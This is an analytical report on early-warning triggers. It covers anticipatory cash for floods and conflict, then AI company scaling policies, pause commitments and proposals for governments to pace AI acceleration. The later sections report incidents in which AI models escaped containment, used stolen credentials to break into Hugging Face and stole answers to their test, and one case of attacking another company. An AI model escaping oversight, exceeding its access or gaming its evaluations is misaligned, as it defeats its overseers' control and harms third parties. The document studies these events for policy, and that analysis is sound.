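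The comparison was not randomised. Families with a working account had slightly more schooling and may also have been better organised in ways the survey missed. When Pople and colleagues looked only at people with no schooling, the gains in welfare remained, but the differences in preparation and lost assets were no longer statistically significant, which may only reflect the smaller sample. The argument that early money lets people do things they couldn't do later depends on those two results, so stronger evidence for them would be useful.

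The cash may also have worked partly as a warning. Only 60 percent of the families who received no cash remembered getting a warning, and an unexpected payment from a UN agency may have persuaded some people that the flood would be bad. The study could not separate the effect of this signal from the effect of the money itself. If much of the benefit came from the warning, a text message would be a far cheaper way to provide it.

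### Early money compared with later money

Pople and colleagues mostly compared early cash with no cash, but a donor needs to know whether early cash does more good than the same amount paid a month later. Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fast Action for Floods* by randomly assigning 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive cash early or later. The amount was the same for every household within a country, about $115 in Nepal and $41 in Bangladesh.

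Before the later groups received their cash, the early groups scored 2.4 percent higher on a standard food index and reported less depression and more satisfaction with life. In Bangladesh they also borrowed less. These differences disappeared once the later groups had received their cash. Christian and colleagues found no significant effect on assets, migration or earnings outside farming in that second round.

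They count this as an overall gain because the early groups had some better weeks and were never worse off afterwards. That is fair, but the gain was relief from hardship, and there is little sign that early cash left families better off in the long run. WFP reports one exception from Nepal, where early cash improved farming outcomes among the households that the flood hit hardest.

Other disasters have given different results. Humphrey and Kurtz (2026), in *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?*, compared evaluations for the charity Mercy Corps:

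- In **northeast Nigeria**, families who got $400 before a flood ate no better than families who got it afterwards. They did more to protect themselves, by reinforcing shelters and preparing to leave.
- In **Mongolia**, $236 before a harsh winter had limited effects on consumption, but helped poorer herders avoid large losses of livestock.
- In **Niger**, cash before a drought improved food security compared with the usual later aid, and made no difference to livelihoods.
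- In **Somalia**, researchers randomly gave families either $210 at once or $70 a month for three months. Only the single payment significantly reduced livestock losses in the short term.

Humphrey and Kurtz suggest that early cash protects livelihoods when the threat is severe, the sum is large and people have a clear window to act. The Somali result supports the point about large payments, because the two groups received the same total. The point about severity is weaker, as they partly admit, because no evaluation set out to test it. They class the floods in the Nepal and Bangladesh trials as relatively moderate, but Christian and colleagues call the Bangladeshi flood severe and cite reports of deaths in Nepal.

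The findings on food are more consistent. A WFP review of 16 studies, half of them on drought, found that early aid improved food consumption, according to Anticipation Hub, a platform for people who work on these programmes. The studies ranged from randomised trials to simple comparisons at the end of a project.

### Late payments and floods that never come

Payments can arrive late even when the trigger works. In Nepal the forecast crossed the threshold on 8 October 2022 and the river peaked the next day. Payments began on 11 October, and about 46 percent of the early group had their money three days after the peak. So half of the best trial of "anticipatory" cash tested fast relief. In Bangladesh payments started on 4 July 2024, two days before the peak. Christian and colleagues give both 18 June and 4 July as the trigger date, so the delay between forecast and payment is unclear.

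Planners cannot learn from either trial how much false alarms cost, because all the villages had flood warnings and then floods, and WFP had chosen the recipients in both groups beforehand. An agency that pays early will sometimes pay the wrong village, and the trials don't measure how much it would gain by waiting until after a flood, when it can see which villages are under water.

Pople and colleagues point out that money sent before a flood that never comes still reaches poor people, who mostly spend it on food. This means a forecast can be much less accurate and still be worth acting on. Suppose a dollar does $1.50 of good before a flood, $1.20 after one, and $1 if there is no flood. If the forecast is right with probability *p*, a dollar sent early does 1.5*p* + (1 − *p*) of good on average, which is more than the $1.20 from waiting when *p* is above 40 percent. If a dollar sent on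 a false alarm did no good, *p* would have to be above 80 percent, and if it did 50 cents of harm, above 85 percent.

Most responses to a threat of violence resemble the last two cases. A needless peacekeeping mission does not feed anyone, and sanctions on a government that was not planning a massacre do harm. Some responses, such as a clinic or a well in a tense district, are more like cash because people can use them whether or not fighting breaks out.

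### Money for plans and money for payments

Anticipatory action has grown quickly. Agencies used it 146 times in 54 countries in 2025, releasing almost $120 million for 9.6 million people, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026). That is about $12.50 a person. In Ethiopia, the early payment of December 2020 reached about one in twenty of the estimated 17 million people the drought eventually affected.

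Germany has been one of the main donors, and its foreign office commissioned an independent evaluation. GPPi's *Getting Ahead of Humanitarian Crises* (2026) reports that early action helped prevent irreversible harm and reduce losses, and that communities clearly preferred it. The evaluators relied on documents, 152 interviews, a survey of partner organisations and visits to Ethiopia, Kenya and Mozambique. This is good evidence of how the programmes ran but weaker evidence of their effects, because people who run or receive a programme have reasons to speak well of it.

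Early action is usually cheaper than late action, but the savings depend on how large the payments are, whether agencies can scale them up and whether they can reuse their plans. These conditions were only partly in place in the cases GPPi examined, which limited the savings. GPPi also found weak links between "build" money, which pays for writing plans, and "fuel" money, which pays for action when a trigger is reached. CARE found the same problem. Most plans depend on short projects, and few have steady funding for training staff, monitoring the trigger or maintaining stocks.

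Plans may go unfunded because a finished plan gives a donor something to show at the end of a grant, while money held for a flood may sit unused for years. But an unfunded plan has the same weakness as a menu of options with no budget, and officials may not discover it until the trigger is reached. GPPi wants Germany to raise the share of its humanitarian budget for anticipatory action from 5 to 10 percent, and to spend more of it on carrying out the planned actions. Because the overall budget has been cut, keeping the 5 percent target would roughly halve the sum.

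### Armed groups react to warnings

Publishing a trigger of 20.35 metres, as WFP has done for the Jamuna, does not affect whether the river floods, but an armed group that learns of a plan can attack before the observers arrive or move to a district that nobody is monitoring. A conflict trigger that would have worked well in the past may therefore stop working once people know about it.

People who would benefit from a response may want to trigger it. If a fund dug wells wherever monitors reported that herders were about to fight, two villages that needed water would learn that a few threats bring a well, while their peaceful neighbours get nothing. The fund could avoid some of this by also digging wells in quiet districts, but then warnings would have little effect on where it digs.

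Successful prevention also makes it harder to judge how accurate warnings are. Cash doesn't stop a flood, so forecasters can compare each prediction with the river whether or not anyone paid. But suppose analysts issue ten warnings of massacres, six of which would come true if nobody acted. If mediators prevent half of those six, only three massacres follow. The warnings were right six times in ten but appear right only three times in ten, and a treasury official could reasonably ask why the government keeps paying for them.

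The record is limited. Because a gauge gives a reading every day, planners can test a proposed trigger against years of old forecasts and count the hits and misses. New mass killings are too rare to test a trigger for a single country that way.

Responses can also require the government's consent. A government facing a flood normally wants help, but one that is planning violence or losing control can deny visas, shut off the internet or insist, as Abiy did, that the matter is internal. Donors may then be unable to spend even money they have already committed. Planners can prepare for refusal by arranging some responses that need no permission, such as supplies stocked across the border for refugees.

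Several features of the flood programmes carry over fairly well to conflict because they don't depend on a hazard that can't react to the programme. These are a readiness stage that allows low-cost preparation on weak evidence, advance checks of payment channels and recipients' names, and money reserved for the response. Automatic release of funds carries over least well, because in Bangladesh it depended on one measurement that everybody trusted and nobody could manipulate, and conflict has no equivalent. A panel that confirms the warning within a day or two would be slower, but could notice when someone was manipulating the indicator.

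It also matters whether a response is meant to stop the violence or to protect people from it. WFP's response was meant to protect people from the river, not to hold it back. An agency can similarly give families money to leave, or stock a clinic in the town where they will probably go. Such steps do some good even if the attackers adapt, but the attackers can still take the land people leave.

### Early aid in places at war

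Most anticipatory action in conflict zones still responds to the weather. The Nigerian programme used a flood forecast in an area where people also faced violence and displacement, and families used the money to protect themselves. Acting early was harder in Somalia, where herders knew the forecasts during the 2021 drought but many hesitated to act on them. Selling animals early meant a loss if the rains recovered, and moving them meant a greater risk of attack. Humphrey and Kurtz doubt that early cash would have removed this dilemma, and consider a single trigger poorly suited to places with several overlapping dangers.

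In January 2025, IGAD launched a two-year project that aims to protect civilians from climate shocks, conflict and displacement together, partly through better early warning, The Star (2025) reported. WFP is among its partners.

A few organisations have gone beyond weather triggers. The Start Network, a group of aid charities, lets its members request money from a shared fund before a crisis, including ahead of elections that may turn violent. Other members then decide whether to approve the request, normally within about three days, much as in a forced review with a budget attached.

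The Danish Refugee Council has tried another approach, using models to forecast how many people will flee their homes over the coming months. Displacement is more practical to forecast than the outbreak of war because it happens often enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes, and because a forecast makes clear what response is needed, such as food and shelter in the towns where people will arrive. Host-government officials can also agree to prepare for new arrivals without admitting who is about to drive them out.

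## Company policies that tie AI research automation to fixed steps

AI systems that can do AI research let a company test more ideas each month, and the better models that result can take over more of the research. If each round goes faster than the last, this could lead to an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI that improves AI makes progress far faster than before.

Several AI companies have written policies for what they will do if AI begins to automate AI research. Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, published the first such policy in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar policies. Like the flood plans in Bangladesh, these policies name a trigger and the steps that follow it. But anyone could read the river gauge on the Jamuna, whereas an AI company decides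 for itself whether it has reached a trigger that might require it to slow down.

### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all have thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic's current version took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's dates from 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it was still the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. The Google column describes the framework as it stood in 2025.

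| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Models could replace all the research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | *High:* as useful as giving every researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. *Critical:* a superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Models have made AI progress substantially faster than before, or could do all the work of a Google AI research team at similar cost |
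| Who declares it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | A governance body inside the company |
| What must follow | A public risk report with outside review, and work towards goals for security, monitoring and alignment | *High:* stronger security. *Critical:* a halt to development until the company has adequate safeguards | Stronger security against theft, and an approved safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
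| What the company may waive | Any delay, except in two situations that depend on rivals | Some safeguards, if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar ones | Parts of the framework, if other developers do not adopt similar measures |

OpenAI has the strictest response, but its threshold is distant. In its example of Critical speed, an improvement that took about 20 weeks in 2024 takes four weeks. At the doubled rate in Anthropic's threshold, it would take ten, so a company could pass Anthropic's threshold long before it passed OpenAI's on speed alone. A superhuman research scientist would also meet the Critical threshold and might come sooner, but OpenAI has given no criterion for recognising one, according to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique on an online forum.

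According to the same critique, OpenAI has never defined the safeguards that would allow work to resume. If the company halted work, its leaders would have to define them while losing money and falling behind competitors. Planning ahead is supposed to avoid making decisions under that kind of pressure.

All three companies leave themselves some freedom in case rivals are less careful. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI added its clause allowing this when it updated the framework. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and would have to announce the adjustment publicly. Flood plans have no such clause, because an aid agency that pays early loses nothing if another agency pays late.

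### What counts as doubling

Anthropic's test has two parts, and meeting either is enough. The first is met if its models can replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $4 billion would meet it.

The second part is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without much help from AI. That rate must also be double the fastest the company saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. Finally, it must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend points to even greater acceleration.

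Doubling the rate of progress could require algorithms to improve three times as fast as normal. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers may need to work about ten times as fast to sustain this, because experiments also need computing power and the easier ideas run out. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that doubling its researchers' productivity would not meet the test.

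In July, Anthropic clarified how its threshold applies when AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose growth in computing power slows so much that progress would fall to half its usual rate, and AI systems doing research bring it back to normal. AI has then doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because progress might continue at the same pace and the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement. This choice is coherent, but a company could come to depend on AI for half its progress without crossing the threshold. If computing power then started growing quickly again, progress could jump with little time to prepare.

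### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. The company kept the protections it already had and moved some stricter ones into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, though it does not treat the goals as hard commitments.

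Anthropic now commits itself to delaying development in only two situations, both of which begin with a model that crosses the research threshold:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has, or will very soon have, such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
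- **Competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither situation covers a close race in which one company has weak safeguards. That seems to roughly describe the present, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In other cases, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing but has not promised to.

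Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for the change. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

Thresholds had also proved hard to apply. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the company admitted they were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its old policy had a lower research threshold, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, the new policy removed the threshold.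 Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk from models pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

That left Anthropic with a single, high research threshold, and so with fewer triggers for modest steps when the evidence is weaker. The company notes that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding responses. The risk reports, due every three to six months, partly fill the gap because they don't depend on anyone declaring that events have crossed a threshold. The same was true of the monthly meetings of Obama's Atrocities Prevention Board.

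Another reason for the change, according to Williams and Freund, is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could bring very burdensome safeguards or even a pause. American officials avoided the word "genocide" for much the same reason. A company should find it easier to be candid about crossing a threshold if it can do so without having to stop work.

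But Williams and Freund point out that dropping the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic had broken its old promise, it would have drawn public scrutiny and possibly attention from regulators. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and a report that admits a high risk while justifying release is unlikely to have the same effect. Other companies might also copy the weaker commitment without copying the reports. Williams and Freund argue that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation that binds everyone.

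Nevertheless, Williams and Freund eventually took a more positive view. Anthropic's promise to pause had always contained an escape clause, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency". The second version widened it to cover any case where a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred honesty about that to a promise it wouldn't keep. But many people had understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them.

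The argument from competition is much weaker against small fixed steps than against an open-ended pause. Williams and Freund suggest, for example, that Anthropic could have required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability, or committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals. Neither step would have put Anthropic far behind a rival.

### Declaring a threshold

If harsh consequences had discouraged candour, Anthropic should have become more willing after February to declare that it had crossed a threshold. The evidence so far is mixed. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too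 high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

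In early November, Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, concluded from the published version that the company had already met it. According to the summary of METR's findings in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, but METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

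The first part of the test, replacing the research staff, is less disputed. In its *System Card* (2026) for the models it released in September, Anthropic judged them well below its human researchers and engineers. METR (2026) was uncertain about their successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

The outcome depends heavily on whether a company must show that a threshold has been met or that its model is still far from it. Under Anthropic's current policy, the threshold counts as met "if we determine" that it is. In 2024, Anthropic instead required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from its thresholds. Nobody could have made that case about a doubling of progress on METR's figures, because their plausible range of 1.3 to 3 includes a doubling.

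OpenAI has used the more cautious approach for a different danger, hacking. After testing a new model, it announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", and treated this as a conclusion under its framework. Earlier that year, an OpenAI model had escaped onto the open internet and attacked another company, and outside experts disagreed about whether this already met the Critical threshold for hacking. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the incident did not count, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe kind of vulnerability.

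Outside testing would help settle such disputes, but companies do not arrange it equally for every risk. The forum critique found that OpenAI's report on its GPT-5.5 model named outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for AI self-improvement.

Anthropic gave METR extensive access to its internal data, and METR could publish its main conclusions freely. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore cannot check much of METR's reasoning. At least 200 Anthropic employees must receive the full risk reports, so some people outside the leadership can compare them with the public account.

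Anthropic's reluctance to declare the threshold may have made little practical difference so far. METR's review gave the public much of the outside scrutiny that a declaration would have required, and the other planned measures are mostly goals Anthropic was already pursuing. This is reassuring about the summer of 2026, but it also means that a declaration would have led to little new action.

### A delay and a waiting period without a trigger

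On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced two further steps in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a follow-up to one from September that called for slower AI development.

The first step was to delay pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to make the model behave more reliably as intended. Amodei wrote that no safety or security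 incident had prompted the delay.

The second step is a waiting period. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model (one of its most capable) for research on improving capabilities. Amodei proposed that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effects of both steps. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic maintained it throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

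Anthropic delayed one training run by six weeks but did not stop its research, so the delay can set it back by only a few days. Its staff and existing models can keep testing ideas through December. When training begins in January, it can use what they have found, so the new model may be better than the one Anthropic would have started training in November.

A waiting period recurs with every new model, so the delays add up. Suppose research with each new model is 1.5 times as fast as with the last. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would take a little over nine days with the new one, so they lose just under five days. After six models, they have lost about four weeks.

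Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They also attribute the modest effect to researchers continuing to work with an AI only slightly behind the newest one. Their figures are close to Lifland's, but they too used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. If that model is wrong about how much research depends on the newest AI, their estimates and Lifland's will be wrong in the same direction.

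### What six weeks can buy

Amodei said Anthropic delayed training to improve security and alignment before the next model existed. The estimate of two to three days would be damning if the main purpose had instead been to postpone dangerous capabilities. A training delay suits the security goal well, because nobody can steal the weights of a model that the company has not trained. If engineers need six weeks to fix a weakness in how the company stores its weights, the delay could succeed completely while barely changing when any new capability arrives. If they need six months, the delay gives them about a quarter of that time.

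The 14-day wait slows the cycle in which AI improves AI, but the finished model already exists during those two weeks and someone could steal it. The wait also gives staff time to test the model before they rely on it for research, and Lifland sees value in practising the technique while the stakes are lower.

Both steps fall far short of Amodei's larger aim. In his September essay, he argued that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would provide about four months. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would slow the research itself.

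How much a company gives up by taking a step is also a poor guide to what the step achieves. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race between companies only a few months apart, so the cost (*C*) in the cost-loss rule may well have been high. The harm averted (*L*) was probably close to zero if the delay was meant to help by postponing capabilities, but could be large if it prevented the theft of a dangerous model.

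In February, Anthropic said that competition prevented it from promising to pause, yet nine months later it delayed a major training run while its competitors carried on. The delay is consistent with the policy, which lets Anthropic pause whenever it chooses. But it suggests that the company could have promised a short delay for a stated purpose, even if it could not have promised an indefinite one.

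A company can delay voluntarily without anyone having to agree that a threshold has been crossed. But competitors and governments cannot plan around such a delay, and the company can end it at will. Commenting in September on earlier temporary changes of pace, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had already asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support international work on the tools for such pacing.

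Adler also wanted companies to use the extra time to put serious preventative controls in place. In the passage announcing the training delay, Amodei gave a minimum length for the delay and referred to a higher standard, but did not explain how anyone would tell whether Anthropic had met that standard. If the company had listed the security and alignment work it planned to finish, an outside reviewer could check the work against the list in January before training began.

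## Proposed government and international steps for an AI acceleration warning

An AI company that slows down alone can lose its position to a rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting although both would be better off cooperating. A government can avoid this problem at home by making every company in the country slow down at once, but it can't command companies abroad, so it would also have to negotiate. Several people and institutions have proposed how governments might do this, but few specify what evidence would make a government start.

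### A one-month pause and a convention

In a January 2026 note for Forethought, a research organisation, the philosopher William MacAskill proposed agreeing in advance on a threshold that marks the start of the intelligence explosion. A panel of leading experts would decide whether AI had crossed it, using AI benchmarks, investment figures and macroeconomic indicators as guidelines.

The United States would promise beforehand to pause frontier AI development for one month when the panel declared this. During that month, it would hold a convention to draft treaties. Other countries could send delegates if they also paused verifiably and refrained from aggression such as stealing model weights. The treaties would go well beyond AI research, and MacAskill's list of topics includes new weapons of mass destruction, resources in space, the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers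 and police, and the rights of digital beings.

MacAskill calls the note work in progress and does not currently plan to pursue the research behind it. It is still useful to examine because it combines a trigger, a named decision-maker, a fixed action (the pause) and a forced decision (the convention).

AI progress may speed up gradually, with no obvious day to act. A panel could create one by declaring that the explosion has begun, and politicians and campaigners could prepare for that day. MacAskill also expects that negotiators would by then understand the danger better and have more capable AI to help them. The threshold for the declaration would have to be reached before any country had become far more powerful than the rest, but late enough for ordinary politicians to see that an explosion might be near.

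One month is very short for negotiating so many treaties. MacAskill compares the convention to the founding of the United Nations. Delegates in San Francisco took two months to finish the UN Charter in 1945, even though the great powers had agreed on much of a draft the previous autumn. MacAskill expects a planned convention to encourage people to do most of the drafting beforehand, as often happens with national constitutions. Without those drafts, the delegates would probably agree on little more than holding another meeting.

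### Incentives, the leader's advantage and speed

The United States might refuse to pause because it is ahead and could gain the most by continuing. MacAskill replies that a pause would make other countries less likely to steal model weights, interrupt supplies or attack before it was too late. He also expects political leaders to be uneasy about an upheaval in which they could lose their positions.

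These are real reasons to pause, but a pause also gives rivals another month to steal the weights. MacAskill acknowledges this and thinks other countries would expect to gain more from the treaties than from theft. That depends on whether they believe the United States will keep the treaties once it is far more powerful than they are. He suggests that the United States might comply voluntarily, or that the treaties could include guarantees, such as moving further AI development into an international project. Such a guarantee would be much more convincing to China, but an American president would find it much harder to accept than a month's delay. His answer on incentives therefore better explains why a country might pause than why it would sign and keep the treaties.

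The promise to pause would be hard to keep, because a government would make it when little was at stake and have to honor it when a great deal was. In February 2026, the month after MacAskill's note, Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause and gave competition as the main reason.

MacAskill also assumes that the leading country is more than a month ahead. The pause would bind all American companies equally, so the lead that matters is the one over China. If American models were six months ahead and Chinese companies kept working at their usual speed, a one-month pause would cut the lead to five months. If AI had doubled their speed, they would make two months of ordinary progress and the lead would shrink to four. MacAskill hopes the convention could be extended, but in this hypothetical example a three-month pause would use up the whole lead at the doubled speed.

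This calculation probably overstates the loss, because slower American development would also leave Chinese companies with less capable models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier*. One month therefore seems acceptable if the American lead is several months, but it might not be if China has already stolen the newest model.

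MacAskill does not define what companies would have to stop. If they stopped only their large training runs, research would continue while the delegates talked. In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days because research continues during the delay. Stopping research too would protect the talks much better, but inspectors would then have to distinguish AI research from everything else companies do with the same chips.

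MacAskill accepts that the plan would fail if AI went from the threshold to overwhelming capability within days or weeks, which he considers very unlikely. His best guess is that this would take months or a few years. In case it happens faster, he suggests that countries agree in advance to pause as soon as AI crosses the threshold.

That removes the delay between the declaration and the pause, but the panel still has to reach a decision. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR's plausible range for the company's speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3 times. Experts with similar evidence could easily disagree for weeks. If they took six weeks to decide while AI progressed at five times its normal speed, AI would make about 30 weeks' worth of normal progress. The pause could instead begin on a provisional vote, which the panel would have to confirm or cancel within the month.

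MacAskill seems too optimistic that calling the convention would have no significant downside if progress turned out to be slow. One commenter on the note imagined the panel declaring an intelligence explosion because AI had met some benchmark, even though progress was plainly not exploding. The companies would lose a month, and the panel much of its credibility. Governments that had sent delegations for nothing would be slower to send them again.

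MacAskill thinks the most compelling alternative to the convention is to regulate as much as possible now. He prefers the convention because people will know more later, although he expects that planning for it would also lead to more regulation beforehand.

### The June and July statements

Two statements from the AI industry in the summer of 2026 discussed slowing down, but neither included a trigger like MacAskill's. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, warned about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. The company wrote that AI had not reached that point but might do so sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

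The post based its warning of acceleration on measurements from inside Anthropic, rather than on an accident. In May, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company added to its software. In the second quarter, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic cautioned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

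Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. It expected to slow or pause its own work if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and it promised to research how to verify this. Verification would be hard because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued might take the lead.

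Anthropic wrote that a credible pause "has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but it did not specify any of these. Its offer to pause depends on what its competitors do, not on any measured rate of progress. If every company makes the same offer, each can wait for another to pause first. A shared threshold could solve this by giving them all the same point at which to pause, provided they trusted whoever did the measuring.

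The statement *Pacing the Frontier* followed in late July. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces its full text and counts 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the statement. As Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the statement did not call for an immediate slowdown.

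The signatories did not propose a trigger for slowing down, a condition for returning to normal speed, or a body to oversee either step. OpenAI came closest to proposing a trigger when it said in its endorsement that acceleration might one day be so high that the world would need to pace it, but it gave no figure. One signatory, Dean Ball of OpenAI, wrote that he did not know whether or when slowing down would be necessary, but that people needed a plan for how to do it.

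The text left the timing open, which made it easier for people who disagree about the danger to sign. Mowshowitz thought the ambiguity was deliberate and right. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the wording was far too soft. He doubted that security measures or oversight would help much once AI began improving itself in earnest.

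The signatories can reasonably start with the tools, because almost any trigger would require a way to check that companies had slowed down. But agreeing on a trigger will probably get harder as companies approach it. Atrocity prevention teams can likewise agree on responses for a country more easily before anyone disputes the forecast. AI companies have less time left for such early agreement, since Anthropic told investors in November that it might imminently cross its own threshold for acceleration.

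To enforce his plan, MacAskill suggested that AI researchers could form a union whose members would stop working if the threshold was crossed and the US government broke its promise to pause. By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, 1,095 of the signatures on the July statement came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, or about 4 percent of their combined staff. Many senior researchers signed, so the share understates the signatories' influence. But signing a request to the government takes much less commitment than refusing to work, and a strike by 4 percent of staff would not stop a company whose AI already writes most of its code.

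### Plans that start with an incident

A week before the July statement, the industry learned of a serious accident. Two models had escaped from OpenAI, used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stolen the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and told the police, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing.

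An incident like this has a victim, a date and a trail of evidence, so officials can tell it happened even if they disagree about how serious it is. It also gets politicians' attention. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lawmakers from several states said that hacking and cheating by AI agents should serve as "a warning shot".

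Planners have mostly prepared for emergencies that center on an event someone could detect and report. In a 2024 study of US preparedness, *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Akash Wasil and colleagues examined three such scenarios: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign power stealing a model's weights, and users evading a public model's safeguards to make biological weapons.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should start an emergency response. It recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of these incidents and criteria for detecting them, and that developers write and practise escalation procedures. It also recommended channels through which company employees could report dangers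 to the government, similar to the alert channel that the Genocide Prevention Task Force proposed for diplomats.

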